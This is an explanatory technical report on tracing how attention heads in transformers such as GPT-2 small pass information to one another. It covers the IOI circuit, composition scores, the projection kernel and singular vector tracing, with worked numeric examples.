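# Tracing which attention heads feed which, token by token, in transformers

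## How attention heads pass information to one another

A transformer is a neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which copy information from one token position to another. Heads in later layers depend on what earlier heads have copied, and a chain of heads can perform a task that one head cannot. Tracing heads means finding, for a given text, which earlier head supplied information to a later one, at which token, and to which of the later head's inputs. This is part of mechanistic interpretability, which explains a trained network's behaviour by the computations of its parts. Much of the published work traces heads in small language models, including GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B.

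### The residual stream

At every token position a transformer maintains one running vector, the residual stream. In GPT-2 small this vector has 768 numbers. It starts as an embedding, which is a learned vector for the token plus a learned vector for its position. The model has 12 layers, and each layer has 12 attention heads and one MLP, a feedforward network that works on a single position at a time. Every head and every MLP computes a vector from the stream and adds it to the stream. Before any given layer, the stream at position i is therefore a plain sum:

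x_i = embedding at i + outputs at i of all earlier heads + outputs at i of all earlier MLPs

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. A component "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and "writes" to it by adding a vector. Whatever a head in layer 2 adds is still part of the sum in layer 9, unless a component in between adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that a few heads and neurons do this.

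Textbooks usually present an attention layer as one unit that joins its heads' outputs end to end and multiplies them by a single output matrix. The same paper shows that this is equivalent to running each head separately and adding the results. Each head therefore contributes its own term to the sum, which a tracer can measure separately.

### One head, step by step

An attention head works on pairs of token positions. It attends from the destination token, i, where it forms its query and writes its output. It attends to the source token, j, which supplies a key and a value. In GPT-2, the source token never comes after the destination token.

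To score a source token, the head multiplies x_i by a learned matrix W_Q, which gives the query, and x_j by a learned matrix W_K, which gives the key. It then takes the dot product of the two. Query and key have r = 64 numbers each in GPT-2 small. Both multiplications are linear, so a single matrix can stand for the pair of them:

score(i, j) = x_i^T Ω x_j, where Ω = W_Q W_K^T

The QK matrix Ω is 768 by 768 but has a rank of at most 64. The query and key sides are therefore each unaffected by at least 704 independent directions of the residual stream.

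The head divides the scores by the square root of r, which is 8 here, and applies a softmax to all the scores of one destination token. The softmax exponentiates each scaled score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive attention weights A_ij that add up to 1. The weights depend only on the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change them. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (Franco and Crovella, 2024) shows a case in GPT-2 small where a head in layer 8 gives one source token a score of 28.1, which becomes an attention weight of about 0.83.

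The output is a weighted sum of source vectors, each passed through two more learned matrices:

output at i = Σ_j A_ij x_j^T W_V W_O

W_V compresses the source vector into a value of 64 numbers, and W_O expands that value to the full width of the residual stream. Their product, the OV matrix, determines what the head writes when it attends to a token, while the QK matrix determines where it attends. Elhage and colleagues point out that the head's output is a linear function of the source vectors when the attention weights are held fixed. (They write vectors as columns, so their matrices appear in the opposite order.) A head with nothing useful to move normally puts its weight on the first token of the text, so a strong link to that token usually doesn't indicate communication.

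These formulas leave out layer normalisation, which rescales each vector before it enters a head. Franco and Crovella fold its fixed weights into the head's own matrices and multiply each contribution by the remaining scale factor for that token. The formulas also leave out the constant terms in queries and keys, which Franco and Crovella handle by appending a 1 to every vector, giving Ω one extra row and column. Some models also rotate queries and keys according to position. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) applies this rotation to the token vectors first, so each head still needs only one Ω.

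### Queries, keys and values as points of contact

Since x_i and x_j are both sums, the score between them splits into many small terms. If o_i^a is the output of component a at position i, and o_j^b the output of component b at position j, then

score(i, j) = Σ_a Σ_b (o_i^a)^T Ω o_j^b

Each term pairs something written at the destination token with something written at the source token, so the credit for it belongs to two components jointly. The value splits in the same way, but into single terms. An upstream head, meaning one in an earlier layer, can accordingly affect a downstream head through three inputs:

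- In Q-composition, the upstream head has written at the destination token and so changes the downstream head's query.
- In K-composition, the upstream head has written at the source token and so changes the key.
- In V-composition, the upstream head has also written at the source token but changes the value, which affects what the downstream head copies and leaves its attention alone.

The terms Q-, K- and V-composition come from Elhage and colleagues. Two heads in V-composition behave almost like one additional head, whose attention pattern and OV matrix are products of the originals. Heads in Q- or K-composition can't be combined this way, because the effect of the composition passes through the softmax. In this report, an edge is a connection from an upstream head to a downstream head through a specified token and input.

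Repeated text provides the standard example. Suppose a text contains the tokens A B and, some way further on, A again, so that B is a good guess for the next token. Two heads are enough to produce that guess:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from B to the A just before it. It writes A's identity into the residual stream at B, in different directions from those that hold B's own identity.
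2. In a later layer, an induction head forms a query at the second A. Its QK matrix gives a high score wherever the token at the destination matches the predecessor recorded at the source.
3. B carries that record, so the induction head attends to B. Its OV matrix copies B's own identity to the second A and raises the model's score for B as the next token.

The edge here runs from the previous-token head to the induction head, through the key input at token B. A map of the induction head's attention would show the link from the second A to B, but not the vector that makes the link possible. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads of this kind in a two-layer model without MLPs. The heads still worked on a random sequence of tokens repeated several times, where knowing which words usually follow one another could not have helped. In models whose residual stream holds position embeddings,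 an induction head can also work without K-composition if an upstream head moves positional information into its query.

### Projection and singular values

Two vectors of equal length can have very different effects on a downstream head, depending on their direction. Projection separates the part of a vector that lies in chosen directions from the rest. In a two-dimensional residual stream, for example, an upstream head F might write (2, 1). The dot product of this output with the unit vector u_1 = (0.6, 0.8) is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so its projection onto u_1 is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). The remainder, (0.8, −0.6), is perpendicular to u_1. The projection onto a subspace spanned by several perpendicular directions is the sum of the projections onto each direction.

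The singular value decomposition supplies directions that suit a particular head. It rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple terms:

Ω = Σ_k σ_k u_k v_k^T

Each term, or slice, has a query-side direction u_k, a key-side direction v_k and a nonnegative strength σ_k. The query-side directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the key-side directions. Slice k adds (x_i · u_k) × σ_k × (v_k · x_j) to the score. This amount is large and positive only if the destination vector x_i has a sizeable component along u_k and the source vector x_j has a sizeable component of the same sign along v_k. A head in GPT-2 small has at most 64 slices with nonzero strength.

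In the two-dimensional picture, let Ω have the rows (6, 0.8) and (8, −0.6). Its decomposition has two slices:

- Slice 1 has strength 10, u_1 = (0.6, 0.8) and v_1 = (1, 0).
- Slice 2 has strength 1, u_2 = (0.8, −0.6) and v_2 = (0, 1).

Let the source vector be (3, 2), and let a further upstream head, G, write (4, −3) at the same destination token as F.

| Head | Output at the destination token | Length | Component along u_1 | Component along u_2 | Added to the score |
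|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | (2, 1) | 2.2 | 2 | 1 | 2 × 10 × 3 + 1 × 1 × 2 = 62 |
| G | (4, −3) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 × 10 × 3 + 5 × 1 × 2 = 10 |

G writes a vector more than twice as long as F's, yet F contributes 62 of the total score of 72. If only slice 1 is kept, the score is still 60 and G contributes nothing. The signal is the part of an upstream output that lies in a subspace the downstream head reads. On the query side, that subspace is the span of the selected u_k, which the literature calls U. On the key side, it is the span of the selected v_k, called V, which is unrelated to the value matrix W_V.

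### Indirect object identification and the 2022 circuit

Most tracing methods have been tested on the same task, indirect object identification (IOI), in which a model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) chose this task in *Interpretability in the Wild* because a short procedure solves it: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. They built prompts from 15 templates, using both orders of the two names in the opening clause.

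Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small ranked the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time. A logit is the model's raw score for a possible next token, and the indirect object's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the subject's. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on the same task. The two percentages probably measure different things, as the higher one records only which of the two names scored higher.

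Wang and colleagues published a circuit for the task, meaning a subset of the model's heads and the connections between them. They worked backwards from the output by path patching, which replaces one head's effect on another with the effect from a different prompt. The circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Each head's name gives its layer and then its number within that layer, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

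In the example sentence, previous-token heads first write at "went", the token after the first "John", that the preceding token was "John". At the second "John", induction heads use this record to attend to "went", while duplicate-token heads attend directly to the first "John". Both types of head write that the name has occurred before and where it occurred. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) then attend from the last token, "to", back to the second "John" and copy this information forward. The information enters the queries of the name-mover heads and lowers their attention to the first "John". The name movers attend mainly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

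| Class | Heads | Destination token | Source token | What the class feeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | token after first "John" | first "John" | keys of the induction heads |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | values of the S-inhibition heads (0.10: keys) |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | token after first "John" | values of the S-inhibition heads (5.8, 5.9: keys) |
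| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | last token | second "John" | queries of the name movers |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | last token | "Mary" | output, in favour of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | last token | names | output, against the name attended to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | last token | mostly names | output, mainly when the name movers are disabled |

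All three kinds of composition occur along this chain. The previous-token heads act through keys, the duplicate-token and induction heads mainly through values, and the S-inhibition heads through queries. Wang and colleagues also tested whether earlier heads feed the queries of the induction heads and found no significant effect.

Several kinds of evidence support some of these roles. The name movers put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the indirect object. In a separate test, the researchers passed the vectors of single name tokens through each name mover's OV matrix and converted the result into scores for the next token. The name itself ranked in the top five in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The eight backup heads are less uniform. Four resemble name movers, while the others divide their attention between the two names or favour "John".

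Later methods use this circuit as a reference. They measure what fraction of the heads or edges in a new trace appear in the circuit (precision) and what fraction of the circuit's heads or edges appear in the trace (recall). Franco and Crovella, for example, reduced their trace to its most frequent edges, and the heads in the reduced trace matched the circuit with a precision of 0.52 and a recall of 0.69. These figures measure accuracy only if the circuit is complete and correct, which there are good reasons to doubt.

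Wang and colleagues give several of these reasons themselves. When they replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences with unrelated names, the logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's, which leaves 87% of the performance. But the circuit did badly on a stricter test, in which they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the results. The two stayed close for random sets of heads and for whole classes of heads, but a search for the worst case found sets for which they differed by as much as 3.09, nearly the whole of the original logit difference. Redundancy is one cause of the difficulty. Disabling all three name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads took over their function.

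The search also left out the MLPs, although the model fails at the task when all MLPs after the first layer are disabled. It did not look for heads that feed the name movers' keys at "Mary" either, on the assumption that a name so early in the sentence would carry little task-specific information. Franco and Crovella's trace does find contributions at that token, very early in the model. Such edges lower a method's precision against the reference circuit, even though they may be real. A precision of 0.52 is therefore hard to interpret on its own, because the unmatched edges may be errors, discoveries or both.

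The 2022 circuit is also an average over many prompts. Franco and colleagues traced individual prompts and found that GPT-2 small uses noticeably different circuits depending on the order of the names, while the circuits in Pythia-160M vary with smaller changes in wording. Transformers can also solve the task with different mechanisms. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained tiny models from scratch on a symbolic version with six names and 60 possible sequences. A model with one layer and two heads solved it perfectly, without any chain of composition. That setting is far simpler than English, but the result is a reason to treat the 26 heads as a finding about GPT-2 small rather than about how transformers in general identify indirect objects.

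### How many edges there could be

GPT-2 small has 66 pairs of an earlier and a later layer, each with 12 × 12 = 144 pairs of heads, for a total of 9,504 pairs of an upstream and a downstream head. Each downstream head has three inputs, so there are 28,512 possible connections. In a 15-token prompt, each connection can run through any of the 15 positions, which gives 427,680 candidate edges. The 2022 circuit uses about 1.1% of all combinations of a head and a token position.

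Discarding the edges that carry nothing hardly shortens the list, because the great majority of upstream heads, Franco and Crovella report, write at least some component into the directions that a given downstream head reads. This is expected from geometry alone. A head's queries depend on at most 64 of the 768 dimensions of the residual stream, and a randomly oriented vector has on average 64/768, or one twelfth, of its squared length in any given 64-dimensional subspace. An upstream head with no functional connection to the downstream head would therefore typically place somewhat more than a quarter of its output's length in the subspace that the downstream head's queries depend on.

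## Screening pairs of heads from their weights alone

A model's weights are the same for every prompt, so a tracer can rank all 9,504 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small before running the model on any text. This takes a few matrix products per pair. The ranking helps identify which connections to examine more closely, though different ways of comparing two heads can produce very different rankings.

### The composition score

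Elhage and colleagues introduced the usual measure, the composition score, in 2021. It multiplies the upstream head's OV matrix by the matrix through which the downstream head reads. It then divides the size of the product by the sizes of the two matrices. Size here means the Frobenius norm, written ‖ ‖, which is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Each input of the downstream head has its own version:

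- Query: ‖OV_up Ω_down‖ / (‖OV_up‖ × ‖Ω_down‖)
- Key: ‖OV_up Ω_down^T‖ / (‖OV_up‖ × ‖Ω_down‖)
- Value: ‖OV_up OV_down‖ / (‖OV_up‖ × ‖OV_down‖)

The key version transposes Ω because the upstream output now enters from the source side. All three scores lie between 0 and 1.

In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, the downstream head's Ω has the rows (6, 0.8) and (8, −0.6) and a norm of √101, or 10.05. Suppose that head F always writes along (2, 1), by an amount that depends only on the first number of the vector it reads. Its OV matrix then has the rows (2, 1) and (0, 0) and a norm of 2.24. The product with Ω has the rows (20, 1) and (0, 0) and a norm of 20.02, so the query score is 20.02 / (2.24 × 10.05) = 0.89. If head G does the same along (4, −3), the product has the rows (0, 5) and (0, 0), and the score is 5 / (5 × 10.05) = 0.10.

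Whether 0.10 is low depends on the width of the residual stream. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, use the singular value decomposition to rewrite the square of the score, which amounts to

score² = Σ_i Σ_j p_i q_j (w_i · r_j)²

The w_i are the directions the upstream head writes, and the r_j are the directions the downstream head reads. The weights p_i and q_j are each direction's share of the total squared strength of its matrix, so each set adds up to 1. Two random unit vectors in d dimensions have an average squared dot product of 1/d, so randomly oriented matrices score about 1/√d, whatever their strengths. That is 0.71 in the two-dimensional example and 0.036 in GPT-2 small, where a score of 0.10 would be well above chance.

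### Why the score misleads

In a two-layer model without MLPs, the key score is large between previous-token heads and induction heads, as expected. The score works less well in larger models. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) computed it in GPT-2 small for heads connected in the 2022 IOI circuit and found that they did not reliably score higher with each other than with a random head.

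One cause is that two heads may share only a narrow channel. For example, two heads in GPT-2 small might each have 64 equally strong directions, randomly oriented except that one direction the upstream head writes is exactly one the downstream head reads. This match is only one of 64 × 64 = 4,096 terms in the sum. It raises the expected score from 0.036 to 0.039, which is easily lost if other pairs' scores differ for unrelated reasons.

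The directions in a real head have unequal strengths, which distorts the score in the opposite way. In the pairs with the highest composition scores in GPT-2 small, Yamagiwa and colleagues found that the largest 10 to 100 of the 4,096 terms usually make up most of the squared score. A high score can therefore come from a few strong directions that happen to align, while a weaker channel that is important to the model's computation adds little to the score.

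The denominators also vary by layer. In GPT-2 small, the norm of the QK matrix is large in layer 0 and falls with depth, whereas the norm of the OV matrix rises. Multiplying a whole matrix by a constant doesn't change the score, but differences in norm can still affect comparisons because the numerator doesn't always grow in proportion to the denominator. For value connections, Yamagiwa and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.39 between the score and its denominator. They suspect that the variation in norms is one reason the score works poorly for comparing heads. The score also changes substantially under a standard preprocessing of the weights that doesn't change the model's output. Finally, the Frobenius norm measures a matrix's effect on inputs spread evenly over all directions, while actual residual-stream vectors are concentrated more in some directions than others.

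### Scoring one component at a time

*Talking Heads* deals with the narrow channel by splitting the upstream head before scoring it. Merullo and colleagues use the singular value decomposition to split the head's OV matrix into 64 components, each of which reads one direction and writes one. They score each component separately against the downstream head's full matrix, so the other 63 don't dilute its score. In the imaginary pair above, the component that writes the shared direction would score 1/√64 = 0.125, more than three times the 0.036 expected of a random component.

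The effect on the IOI circuit was large. The S-inhibition heads, which lower the name movers' attention to the repeated name, each had one component that dominated the connection to name mover 9.9. Component 2 of head 8.6 (written 8.6.2, counting from zero) scored five standard deviations above the head's average component. The duplicate-token head 3.0 had two such components in its value connection to the S-inhibition heads. Key connections did not show the same pattern. In the published circuit, the previous-token head 4.11 feeds the keys of induction head 5.5, but none of its components stood out, so a screen by components could miss this type of connection.

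A high score describes only the weights, so Merullo and colleagues also tested what the components do. They set one singular value of an S-inhibition head to zero, rebuilt the head's weights and ran the model on IOI sentences. They measured the attention that head 9.9 gives to the correct name minus the attention it gives to the first mention of the repeated name. Removing a head's highest-scoring component generally reduced this difference by 7–14%, except in head 7.3, where removing it alone had little effect.

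In the reverse experiment, keeping only the top-scoring component in each of the S-inhibition heads that affected the measure lowered the average difference from 0.7 to 0.3, so a few directions preserved close to half of the effect. Keeping only each head's strongest component instead, the one with the largest singular value, left a difference of 0.04. The size of a singular value is thus a poor guide to which component a downstream head uses, and some tracing methods select which directions to keep based on the prompt.

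These components also control attention directly. Merullo and colleagues replaced the output of head 8.10 with multiples of the single direction that its component 1 writes. Scaling it one way made 9.9 avoid the first name in the sentence, and scaling it the other way made 9.9 avoid the second, regardless of which name was the right answer. The direction therefore encodes a position in the sentence rather than a particular name. They also swapped the activations in these subspaces between minimally different sentences. This removed 97.5% of the logit difference between the names but changed the model's answer in only 35% of cases. The corresponding figures were 111.5% and 45.1% for a direction that other researchers had trained for this purpose.

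The same channel was also useful outside IOI, in a synthetic task where the model reads a list of objects, then a second list with one of them missing, and has to name the missing object. Setting three of the S-inhibition components according to the position of the right answer raised accuracy on three-object lists from 64% to 86%. The experimenters used the answer to choose the setting, so the gain shows that the channel can steer retrieval, but not that the model got better at the task by itself.

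The method's main weakness for screening is that it needs a known head or component to start from. Merullo and colleagues knew from the published circuit which heads to decompose. Starting from the known component 7.9.6, they could pick out many of the circuit's other heads by their scores, but they judged by eye which ones stood out. Query and key scores are also harder to use in models that rotate queries and keys by position, because no single Ω applies at every distance between tokens. Merullo and colleagues nevertheless found signs of a similar arrangement in Pythia-160M, where path patching pointed to an inhibition head, 6.6, that acts on a mover head, 9.5, mainly through one component. An induction head, 4.11, had a high value score with that component.

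### Comparing the subspaces

The projection kernel ignores the strengths and compares only the directions. The upstream head can write into a 64-dimensional subspace, which the rows of its W_O span. The downstream head's query, key or value reads from another, which the columns of its W_Q, W_K or W_V span. Choose perpendicular unit vectors that span each subspace, and put them in the columns of B_write and B_read. Then

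kernel = ‖B_write^T B_read‖² = Σ_i cos² θ_i

The θ_i are the principal angles between the subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest among directions perpendicular to those already chosen, and so on up to the 64th. The kernel is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 64 for identical ones. If they share exactly five dimensions and are otherwise perpendicular, the kernel is 5.

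For random subspaces, Yamagiwa and colleagues derive an expected value of 64²/768 = 5.33, and their formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.11. The spread of values from actual heads did not fit the theoretical curve well, even for the type of comparison closest to the random case, so a value's distance from 5.33 shouldn't be treated as a significance test.

The kernel and the composition score agree on most pairs but disagree on the highest-scoring ones, which are the pairs a screen is meant to find. Over all pairs in GPT-2 small, their rank correlations are between 0.84 and 0.89 for the three inputs. Among pairs in the top 3% of either measure, the correlations drop to between −0.25 and 0.19. Some of this drop comes from the selection, since a pair can enter the group by scoring high on just one measure. But the heads in the two top lists also differ. The kernel's 20 highest query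 connections include those from S-inhibition head 8.10 to name mover 9.6 and to two backup name movers, and its highest key connections include several from previous-token heads to induction heads. The composition score's top pairs include many early heads with no known role in the task, and often link heads many layers apart.

To compare the measures numerically, Yamagiwa and colleagues labelled 36 of the 144 heads as belonging to an IOI-related class. They ranked all pairs by each measure and checked how early the labelled heads appeared. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. They repeated the test on BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct with labels from other work.

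| Model | Measure | Query | Key | Value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Projection kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 | 0.395 |
| GPT-2 small | Composition score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 | 0.265 |
| BLOOM-560M | Projection kernel | 0.358 | 0.283 | 0.164 | 0.268 |
| BLOOM-560M | Composition score | 0.151 | 0.157 | 0.114 | 0.141 |
| Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct | Projection kernel | 0.247 | 0.369 | 0.137 | 0.251 |
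| Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct | Composition score | 0.140 | 0.275 | 0.156 | 0.190 |

A quarter of the heads in GPT-2 small are labeled, so a random ranking would score about 0.25. The composition score averages 0.265, which is barely better. The kernel is clearly better for queries and keys but adds little for values, where two general measures of similarity between matrices reached 0.409 and 0.428.

The test is indirect, because a measure scores well by finding labelled heads, whether or not one head in a pair feeds the other. The known links from duplicate-token and induction heads to the keys of the S-inhibition heads are also missing, even from the kernel's top 30 for keys.

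A more basic limit is that the kernel corrects for unequal strengths but still adds up all 64 directions. In the imaginary pair with one shared direction, it would rise from 5.33 to about 6.2 on a scale that ends at 64. Scoring by component is better than the kernel for finding a channel of one or two dimensions, but worse for finding broad overlap. Broad overlap can also have causes other than a task-specific connection. Head 4.7 in GPT-2 small has high kernel values with many heads before and after it, and it attends to its own position more than most heads do. It may pass on what earlier heads wrote at that token, but the residual stream would carry that information forward anyway.

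Both measures are harder to apply to newer architectures. In grouped-query attention, which is common in recent large models, several heads share the same key and value weights, so their scores for those inputs are tied. Both measures also leave out the MLPs and layer normalisation.

### Starting from a subspace known to matter

Sometimes an experiment has already identified a few directions that carry information the model needs, and the tracer wants to know which heads read them. Let B hold k perpendicular unit vectors that span those directions. The share of a head's query weights that lies in the subspace is

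‖B^T W_Q‖² / ‖W_Q‖²

A randomly oriented head would have a share of about k/d, which is 0.4% for three directions in GPT-2 small. Heads far above this level are candidates for reading the subspace through their queries. Replacing W_Q with W_V ranks heads by how much of the subspace they could copy. For queries, Ω is safer than W_Q, because rescaling W_Q and W_K against each other can change the share computed from W_Q without changing any attention score.

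In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) located subspaces that suit this use in models far larger than GPT-2 small. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model is asked what one of them believes a container holds. They replaced activations in one story with those from another and checked whether the answer changed as predicted. Patching layers 34 to 52 of Llama-3-70B-Instruct showed that the last token carried a pointer to the correct drink, recording whether the story mentioned it first or second. The drink itself was present only after layer 56.

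Prakash and colleagues took the subspaces from the singular vectors of the model's activations, training a mask to select the vectors whose replacement produced the predicted answer. In these two tests, patching only the selected directions worked as well as patching the whole activation vector. Each test used 80 cases, all from stories the model had answered correctly.

These results narrow the search for the heads that fetch the drink. Such a head should sit roughly between layers 52 and 56, its query should read the pointer at the last token, and its value should read the drink at the token where the story names it. Ranking the heads in those layers by the two shares would give a short list. The ranking would still depend on prompts, because the subspaces do, and any errors in the subspaces would affect it. If the trained mask has selected directions that change the answer when patched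 but that the model doesn't normally use, heads aligned with those directions will rank high even if they don't fetch the drink.

### Use on a given prompt

The highest-scoring component in the weights for the queries of name mover 9.9 is 8.3.0, which comes from a head outside the published IOI circuit rather than from an S-inhibition head. Removing it lowered Merullo and colleagues' measure of inhibition by less than 0.01. In other text, head 8.3 tends to attend to words that would suit what comes next. After a verb, it put about 35% of its attention on an earlier noun if that noun was a likely object and about 5% if it wasn't. Adding a large multiple of the component's output to the residual stream raised 9.9's attention from 9% to 12% on average for the token that 8.3 attended to, but the results were inconsistent across examples. The connection may well be real, but it contributed almost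 nothing to IOI, the task that made 9.9 well known.

The scores also don't show which tokens are involved. The S-inhibition heads act on the name movers through the query at the last token, and Yamagiwa and colleagues note that their diagram of kernel values can't show this. A high key score doesn't indicate at which of the prompt's tokens the upstream head wrote something for the downstream head to read. The upstream head may have written nothing useful at some of them, and the pair's score would be the same.

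## Measuring what upstream heads write into the subspaces a head reads

Tracing what passed between two heads on a particular prompt requires the vectors the model computed for that prompt. Singular vector tracing (SVT), which Franco and Crovella introduced in 2024, takes them from a single ordinary run of the model. For one downstream head and one pair of tokens, SVT finds the slices of Ω that produce the attention score. It then measures how much each upstream head wrote along the directions of those slices.

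In a three-dimensional example, the downstream head's Ω is diag(4, 1, 1), a matrix with 4, 1 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The destination vector x_i is (2, 1, 3) and the source vector x_j is (3, 2, −1). At the destination token, upstream head A wrote (1.5, 0, 0), head B wrote (0.5, 0, 3) and head C wrote (0, 1, 0). The example leaves out the embedding and the MLPs, so these outputs add up to x_i.

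### Splitting one score into slices

Slice k adds (x_i · u_k) × σ_k × (v_k · x_j) to the score. The coordinate axes can serve as the singular vectors of this Ω, so u_1 and v_1 are both (1, 0, 0), and likewise for the other axes.

| Slice | x_i · u_k | σ_k | v_k · x_j | Added to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 24 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 |

The score is 24 + 2 − 3 = 23. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 such terms, typically a few large positive ones and many others of either sign. SVT treats terms that cancel one another out as noise. More precisely, the noise is the largest set of slices whose terms sum to zero or less, and the remaining slices form the selected set S.

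To find S, we sort the terms from lowest to highest and add them until the next one would push the total above zero. Here −3 and 2 give −1, and adding 24 would give 23, so slices 2 and 3 are noise and S contains only slice 1. The selected terms are always positive, and their sum exceeds the full score by less than the smallest of them. Here the sum is 24 and the score is 23.

Whether a slice counts as signal depends on the other slices' terms as well as its own. If the last number of x_i were 1 instead of 3, the terms would be 24, 2 and −1, and S would contain slices 1 and 2, even though slice 2's term is unchanged. Franco and Crovella call the rule a heuristic and suspect that it is too permissive. The rule also fails for negative scores, because all the slices together then meet the definition of noise, which leaves S empty. SVT avoids most of these cases by tracing only firing heads, meaning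 those that place more than 50% of their attention on one source token.

### From selected slices to contributions

The matrices that project a vector onto the query-side subspace U and the key-side subspace V are

P_U = Σ_{k in S} u_k u_k^T and P_V = Σ_{k in S} v_k v_k^T

The value matrix W_V plays no part in this calculation, although it shares a letter with V. U and V happen to be the same line in this example, so mixing them up would go unnoticed, but in a real head they generally differ.

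In the example, P_U x_i is (2, 0, 0) and P_V x_j is (3, 0, 0). Combining these signals through Ω gives 24. The remainders, (0, 1, 3) and (0, 2, −1), give −1. Combining a signal on one side with a remainder on the other always gives zero, because each slice pairs u_k only with its own v_k. An arbitrary choice of 64 directions on each side would give 64 × 64 = 4,096 terms instead of 64.

SVT applies the same projections to the output of each upstream head. If the head wrote o_i at the destination token and o_j at the source token, its contributions through the two tokens are

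- at the destination: Σ_{k in S} √σ_k (u_k · o_i)
- at the source: Σ_{k in S} √σ_k (v_k · o_j)

The square root divides a slice's strength equally between the two tokens. An upstream head that contributes through both tokens has two separate edges to the downstream head.

| Head | Output at the destination | Length | Projection onto U | Contribution | Actual change in the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
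| A | (1.5, 0, 0) | 1.5 | (1.5, 0, 0) | 2 × 1.5 = 3 | 18 |
| B | (0.5, 0, 3) | 3.0 | (0.5, 0, 0) | 2 × 0.5 = 1 | 6 − 3 = 3 |
| C | (0, 1, 0) | 1.0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 2 |

B's output is the longest, but most of it lies along the third axis, which the selected slice doesn't read. SVT then keeps the fewest heads that supply at least 70% of the total contribution, which here is just A.

Contributions through the source token are calculated the same way. If a fourth head, D, wrote (2, 4, 0) at the source, its projection onto V would be (2, 0, 0) and its contribution would be 2 × 2 = 4.

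When S has a single slice, multiplying a contribution by the total on the other side converts it to points of attention score. The source vector's total is 2 × 3 = 6, so A's contribution of 3 on the destination side is worth 3 × 6 = 18 points. The destination vector's total is 2 × 2 = 4, so D's contribution of 4 on the source side is worth 4 × 4 = 16 points.

When S contains several slices, no single factor converts a head's contribution into points of the score, because the formula leaves out how much of each direction the other token contains. Suppose S contained slices 1 and 2. A head that wrote (1, 0, 0) and a head that wrote (0, 2, 0) would each contribute 2, but the first would add 12 points to the score and the second would add 4. Replacing √σ_k with σ_k (v_k · x_j) would give the exact number of points within the selected slices. ACC++ (2026), a later tracing method by Franco, Rohr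 and colleagues, calculates each signal's effect on the score this way.

The contributions also omit terms outside S. B's component along the third axis lowers the score by 3 points, so B's net effect is half the contribution computed from its projection. Franco and Crovella report that strongly negative terms help determine when a head does not fire, but SVT traces only positive contributions.

A more serious weakness of the noise rule is that it considers one score at a time, while the softmax depends on the differences between scores. Suppose the head could also attend to a source token with the vector (3, −1, −1). Its three terms are 24, −1 and −3, so its score is 20. The original source token scores 3 points higher, and the whole difference comes from slice 2, which the rule discarded. Slice 1 adds 24 to both scores, so it doesn't affect which token gets more attention. C wrote the original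 token's component in slice 2, but its measured contribution is zero. Partly for this reason, ACC++ has replaced the noise rule with a selection based on the attention weight itself.

### How many slices a head uses

Franco and Crovella applied the noise rule to 256 IOI prompts of 14 to 20 tokens, excluding heads that attended to the first token. Firing heads in GPT-2 small typically used 20 or fewer of their 64 slices, often only two or three, and the number varied with the head's function.

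| Head | Role | Slices selected when firing |
|---|---|---|
| 4.11 | Previous-token | mostly one |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | about six that recur from prompt to prompt |
| 9.9 | Name mover | a larger set, with 12 slices appearing in at least 100 firings |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | a broad set |

These differences make sense because recognising the preceding token could require only one direction that marks adjacent positions, whereas checking whether two tokens are identical requires comparing them in many respects.

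Franco and Crovella found similarly low counts on the first 21 tokens of 256 passages from The Pile, a large collection of mixed text, so the sparsity isn't specific to IOI sentences. On IOI prompts where the four heads in the table were not firing, each head still used a small and consistent set of slices, but a completely different set from the one it used when firing. A tracer therefore can't reuse one fixed list of slices for a head across every token pair.

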